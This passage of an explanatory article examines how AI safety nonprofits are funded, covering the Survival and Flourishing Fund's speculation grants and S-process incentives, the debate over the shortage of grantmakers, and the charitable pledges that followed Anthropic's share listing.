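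SFF's speculation grants can be much larger. About 40 people, including Mowshowitz and Habryka, can each approve grants from a personal budget, typically $400,000. Together they had about $20 million in early 2025, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, up from $4 million when the programme began. If the next S-process round recommends more for the same project, SFF deducts the speculation grant from that amount. If the round recommends less, the project keeps the speculation grant.

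SFF gives these speculators a reason to choose carefully. Suppose Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant. In the next round, recommenders judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best opportunity in that round. Tallinn decides how much to put back into all the speculators' budgets, and in SFF's example this is three times the total judged value of their grants, so Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to give. If the recommenders had thought her grant worthless, she would have had $150,000.

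Applicants for speculation grants have to fill in SFF's full form. "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less," SFF tells them. The fundraiser thought this made some sense for organizations but was too much for an individual. SFF cannot fund individuals unless a charity agrees to receive the money for them.

A speculation grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can come within a week, but SFF sets no fixed deadline. In guidance updated in March 2026, SFF said that most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month. Charities then typically receive the money in about 20 business days, though legal checks can add one to three months. A full S-process round takes six to eight months.

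The fast grant has also become the usual way into the slower main round. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guaranteed consideration only to applicants who had already won a speculation grant, and said that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add other applicants but rarely do, so an organization that no speculator backs will probably not be considered in the main round either.

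## What costs remain when applying is quick?

Zvi Mowshowitz, one of six recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2021, thought that applying took very little effort and that a group should at least send in an honest application, even a hasty one. He knew of one group that applied expecting a refusal and got one, and he still thought it had been right to try. Yet his account of the round describes many problems that a shorter form would not have solved.

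The biggest problem was the recommenders' lack of time. Their advice determined where $9.6 million went. They held four meetings, each lasting hours, read applications and talked to some applicants. But they investigated only some of the groups, and usually one person did this without spending many hours on it. Otherwise they relied on their existing opinions of a group or on earlier funders' decisions. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants with, in Mowshowitz's words, "remarkably little" to support the decision.

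This favours groups that insiders already know. These groups are more likely to have heard of the round and to know what recommenders look for. A recommender who knows a group's director, or trusts someone who does, can skip hours of checking. In 2021 it also helped to belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Mowshowitz, who is not a member, thought the other recommenders gave groups in the movement the benefit of the doubt because they expected them to follow the rules. Most of the money went to groups that used the movement's name or branding, but he doesn't say what share of applicants did, so this alone doesn't prove favouritism.

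Later feedback from SFF supports this. One recommender, explaining a rejection to a Washington advocacy group, admitted to not being a Washington insider and to having mainly deferred to people there. That may have been wise, but it meant the group was in effect judged by people who may never have read its application, and it had no way of knowing who they were.

Being known can also hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone because of his ties to the group, and he thinks this cost it a decent amount of money. A vague remark about a group's competence could also do a lot of damage. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, got less than it otherwise would have because of a complaint that it had miscalculated the yearly risk of nuclear war and not corrected the error. Mowshowitz redid the calculation and still found plenty of benefit.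 ALLFED later disputed that it had made a mistake, but revised its model.

The pressure to do legible work was just as strong as with a long form. Mowshowitz thought that a group with several small, concrete results looked competent, while one that had tried a few very ambitious projects without results looked suspect. He wrote that people notice this after a while and adjust.

### Why it pays to ask for more

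The S-process software gave applicants a reason to ask for too much. For each project, a recommender entered the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would stop being useful, and the shape of the curve between them. By default the value fell in a straight line, so if the first dollar is worth 1 and money stops being useful after L dollars, the xth dollar is worth 1 − x/L. The recommender funds the project until a dollar would do more good elsewhere. If a dollar elsewhere is worth c, the project gets L × (1 − c), which grows in proportion to L.

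Mowshowitz imagines a group called GoodCause that can use no more than $200,000. Suppose the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the last useful dollar. Suppose also that a dollar elsewhere is worth half as much as GoodCause's first dollar. If the recommender enters $200,000 as the last useful dollar, GoodCause gets $100,000. If the recommender enters $400,000, it gets $200,000. With the accurate $200,000 figure, GoodCause would get the full amount only if the money had no other good use. Bending the line into a curve would raise the grant, but Mowshowitz says GoodCause would still get less than $200,000.

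A recommender who wants GoodCause to get its $200,000 therefore needs an excuse to write down $400,000. The applicant can supply one by describing what it would do with more money, even if it would only skip fundraising next year. A group that asks for exactly what it needs doesn't give the recommender that excuse.

After the grant arrives, a group that has said it can use $400,000 is under pressure to spend whatever it gets, because donors may stop giving to a group that keeps money in the bank. Mowshowitz compares this to government departments that make sure they use up their budgets. A group that spends the money and grows can point to its growth when it next applies, so it has little reason to stay small or to close once its job is done. The recommenders told a few groups that they didn't need to hurry to spend their grants, but Mowshowitz had no idea whether this would work. A group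 would have to believe that SFF meant it and that spending faster wouldn't impress other funders.

### More good applications, no more time

In 2021 the recommenders had more money than they knew how to allocate. Mowshowitz thought any one of them, if given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. Applicants mostly had to be good enough, and being excellent helped less than one might expect.

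Mowshowitz found plenty of worthy applications when he returned as a recommender in 2024, and still more in 2025, many from groups that were growing beyond SFF's ability to support them. In both years he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applicants. In 2025 he also gave low priority to some categories, including groups that train new people, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. Even an excellent application from a training group could therefore have failed to win his support.

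The same haste by recommenders probably does more harm now that good groups compete for the same dollars. When money was plentiful, a hurried recommender was likely to fund something mediocre, but now they are more likely to turn down a good group, whose director then has to apply elsewhere.

In 2021, Mowshowitz suggested hiring assistants to do some of the research. He worried that this would bias decisions towards whatever an assistant could evaluate, but hoped the extra depth would outweigh that bias.

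### The dispute over grantmakers

Jason Green-Lowe thinks funders' decisions are so informal because their grantmakers lack expertise. He ran the Center for AI Policy, the Washington advocacy group mentioned above, which had stopped operating for lack of money by June 2025. The refusals he received contained no scores or targets, and LTFF sent a form letter. He looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, LTFF, SFF and Macroscopic Ventures) and found essentially nobody who had made grants at a mainstream foundation.

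Before working on AI, Green-Lowe spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Applicants knew the scoring in advance. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. He wants AI safety funders to publish similar criteria. Under his proposal, they could still overrule the scores if they explained why. He estimates that half a percent of what Open Philanthropy spends on AI governance would pay for a couple of people to do this full-time.

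His best argument is about wasted effort. He says that if he had known in 2023 what funders expected, he might have refused to start the job, or run the centre, which spent about $2 million, differently. Clear criteria would let some groups see before applying that they had no chance, which would save more time than a shorter form.

The case for bringing in homelessness experts is weaker. Their skill at scoring shelters may not carry over, because nobody can count averted catastrophes the way an official can count apartments, and Green-Lowe himself says that AI governance gives funders very little feedback to learn from. Published points would also make the legibility problem worse, because directors would plan their year around them. Green-Lowe replies that a funder who counts meetings with Congress can also score their quality, and keep adding factors until the score is about right, but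 each new factor gives applicants something else to document.

Oliver Habryka, who has made grants for LTFF, replied to him in the comments that very few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers, though many will do about ten hours a week. Assessing a part-timer's judgement takes as long as assessing a full-timer's, he wrote, and part-timers tend to leave sooner. He added that funders can't easily pay high salaries because people in the nonprofit world are quick to suspect self-dealing. Another commenter had heard from grantmakers that a bigger team also needs managers, who are even harder to assess.

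Suppose finding one good grantmaker takes 400 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week makes up that time in ten weeks, but someone who works ten hours a week needs forty. This problem applies to LTFF, where the grantmaker Linchuan Zhang described his colleagues as "very part-time" in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*. It is a much weaker excuse for a funder that can offer full-time jobs. Green-Lowe asked whether funders could hire experienced people full-time to check budgets and performance targets and leave the technical questions to part-time advisers. That seems worth trying.

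Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that funders can hire more staff. Its technical safety team tripled in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, who works there, says the money did about as much good per dollar as before, though that is a funder's judgement of its own work. Some recruits came straight from university and quickly became useful. But the team still had only three people investigating grants in late 2025.

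AI safety grantmakers are scarce, whoever is to blame. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do the job, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would average at least $17 million each. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, warns in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that the job has no well-developed entry route and that candidates usually need both knowledge of AI safety and professional experience. Funders who insist on both will keep finding few suitable people.

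Having more grantmakers would shorten the wait and let them read each application properly, but it wouldn't necessarily help unknown groups much. Hazell says that grantmakers also create grants themselves, for instance by headhunting founders. A founder recruited this way may have very little fundraising to do, but grantmakers can only recruit founders they have heard of.

### What donors hear

Jaan Tallinn handed his giving over to SFF's recommenders largely to protect himself from being courted by people who wanted funding. Mowshowitz calls the problem "a huge deal" and thinks it can endanger a donor's social life and the quality of the information he gets. Someone who hopes for a grant has a reason not to tell the donor that one of his projects is going badly.

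Delegation moves some of this pressure onto the recommenders. In 2021, Mowshowitz, Habryka and Beth Barnes published their names, while the other three recommenders stayed anonymous. Anonymity keeps strangers from courting a recommender, but friends may well know who the recommender is, which gives insiders another advantage. The recommenders also had to consider what Tallinn wanted, since it was his money.

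Few donors can set up their own panel of judges, as Tallinn did. A software engineer with $1 million to give away can't, and there may soon be many such engineers.

### The Anthropic money

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed its shares in November 2026, and the Associated Press reports that many of them will become millionaires. The sums promised to charity are very large, but almost none of the money is available yet. The table gives the amounts and dates from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), a Fortune article published four days after trading began.

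| Source | Amount promised | Share price used | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | $112 billion | $83 | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $23 billion | $95 | Mostly by May 2027 |
| Company match for employees | About $53 billion | $95 | No date given |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable |

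The founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will get the money or when. The total also depends on the share price. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private valuation. Within a month, the same 80% was worth $112 billion.

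Anthropic's employees are closer to giving. Canelakes explains that most shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days, though this limit may end earlier, after the results for the first quarter of 2027. About half the staff are in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in an offer that opened in February, so some staff may already have cash.

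Even a completed gift may not reach a working charity for years. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor sets money aside for charity and chooses the recipients later. The law doesn't require these funds to pay anything out each year.

The Public Benefit Fund may not help small AI safety groups. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular populations, and gives job disruption as an example of a problem to work on. The paper lists AI safety research among the work Anthropic does internally. The fund also won't use its Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying, which is part of what policy groups do.

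Some donations have already begun, but they aren't going to AI safety research groups. Anthropic has promised $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through the San Francisco Foundation, which shares the abbreviation SFF with Tallinn's fund but is unrelated to it. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter, the charity GLIDE and a toy programme. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

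Some AI safety groups can't take this money, or probably won't be offered it. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. According to Transformer, critics of the industry, such as PauseAI and MIRI, are also unlikely to get much.

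### Will more donors mean less fundraising?

Money from many new donors has advantages for the groups that can accept it. A donor who works as an engineer at an AI company may understand a technical project without a long explanation. A group with many donors also loses less if one funder changes its mind. Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups in particular need a variety of funders, because a right-of-centre group is more credible with right-of-centre money and a European one with European money.

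The effect on a director's time depends mostly on the size of the gifts. Suppose she needs $150,000, each approach to a donor takes an hour, and one in four succeeds. If the average gift is $5,000, she needs thirty donors and spends 120 hours, six times Coefficient Giving's estimate for one of its investigations. If the average gift is $50,000, she needs three donors and spends 12 hours. Anthropic's three-for-one match could greatly reduce the hours she needs, since it turns $12,500 of an employee's shares into $50,000. But an hour is probably too little for a donor who wants to meet the staff and hear from them every year.

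In late 2026, nonprofits were preparing for gifts that many Anthropic employees couldn't make until spring, and some were already getting to know the donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, had spent months working out how to expand and had raised money to supply many more of the mobile phones its recipients need. Neither is an AI safety group, and neither reported how many hours this work took.

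The new donors may not want dozens of these conversations either. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. Coefficient Giving already invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. If the new donors accept, directors will have fewer people to approach, but their applications will go to the same few overworked grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over the next several years, and that a "tiny number" of advisers are the bottleneck for most of it.

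Mowshowitz would prefer that employees of AI companies not leave too much of their giving to big institutions. He suggests that they compare notes with people they know and trust, which would save each donor a lot of research time. This would do little for a director whom none of them has met, so she would still have good reason to spend the spring in San Francisco meeting donors.
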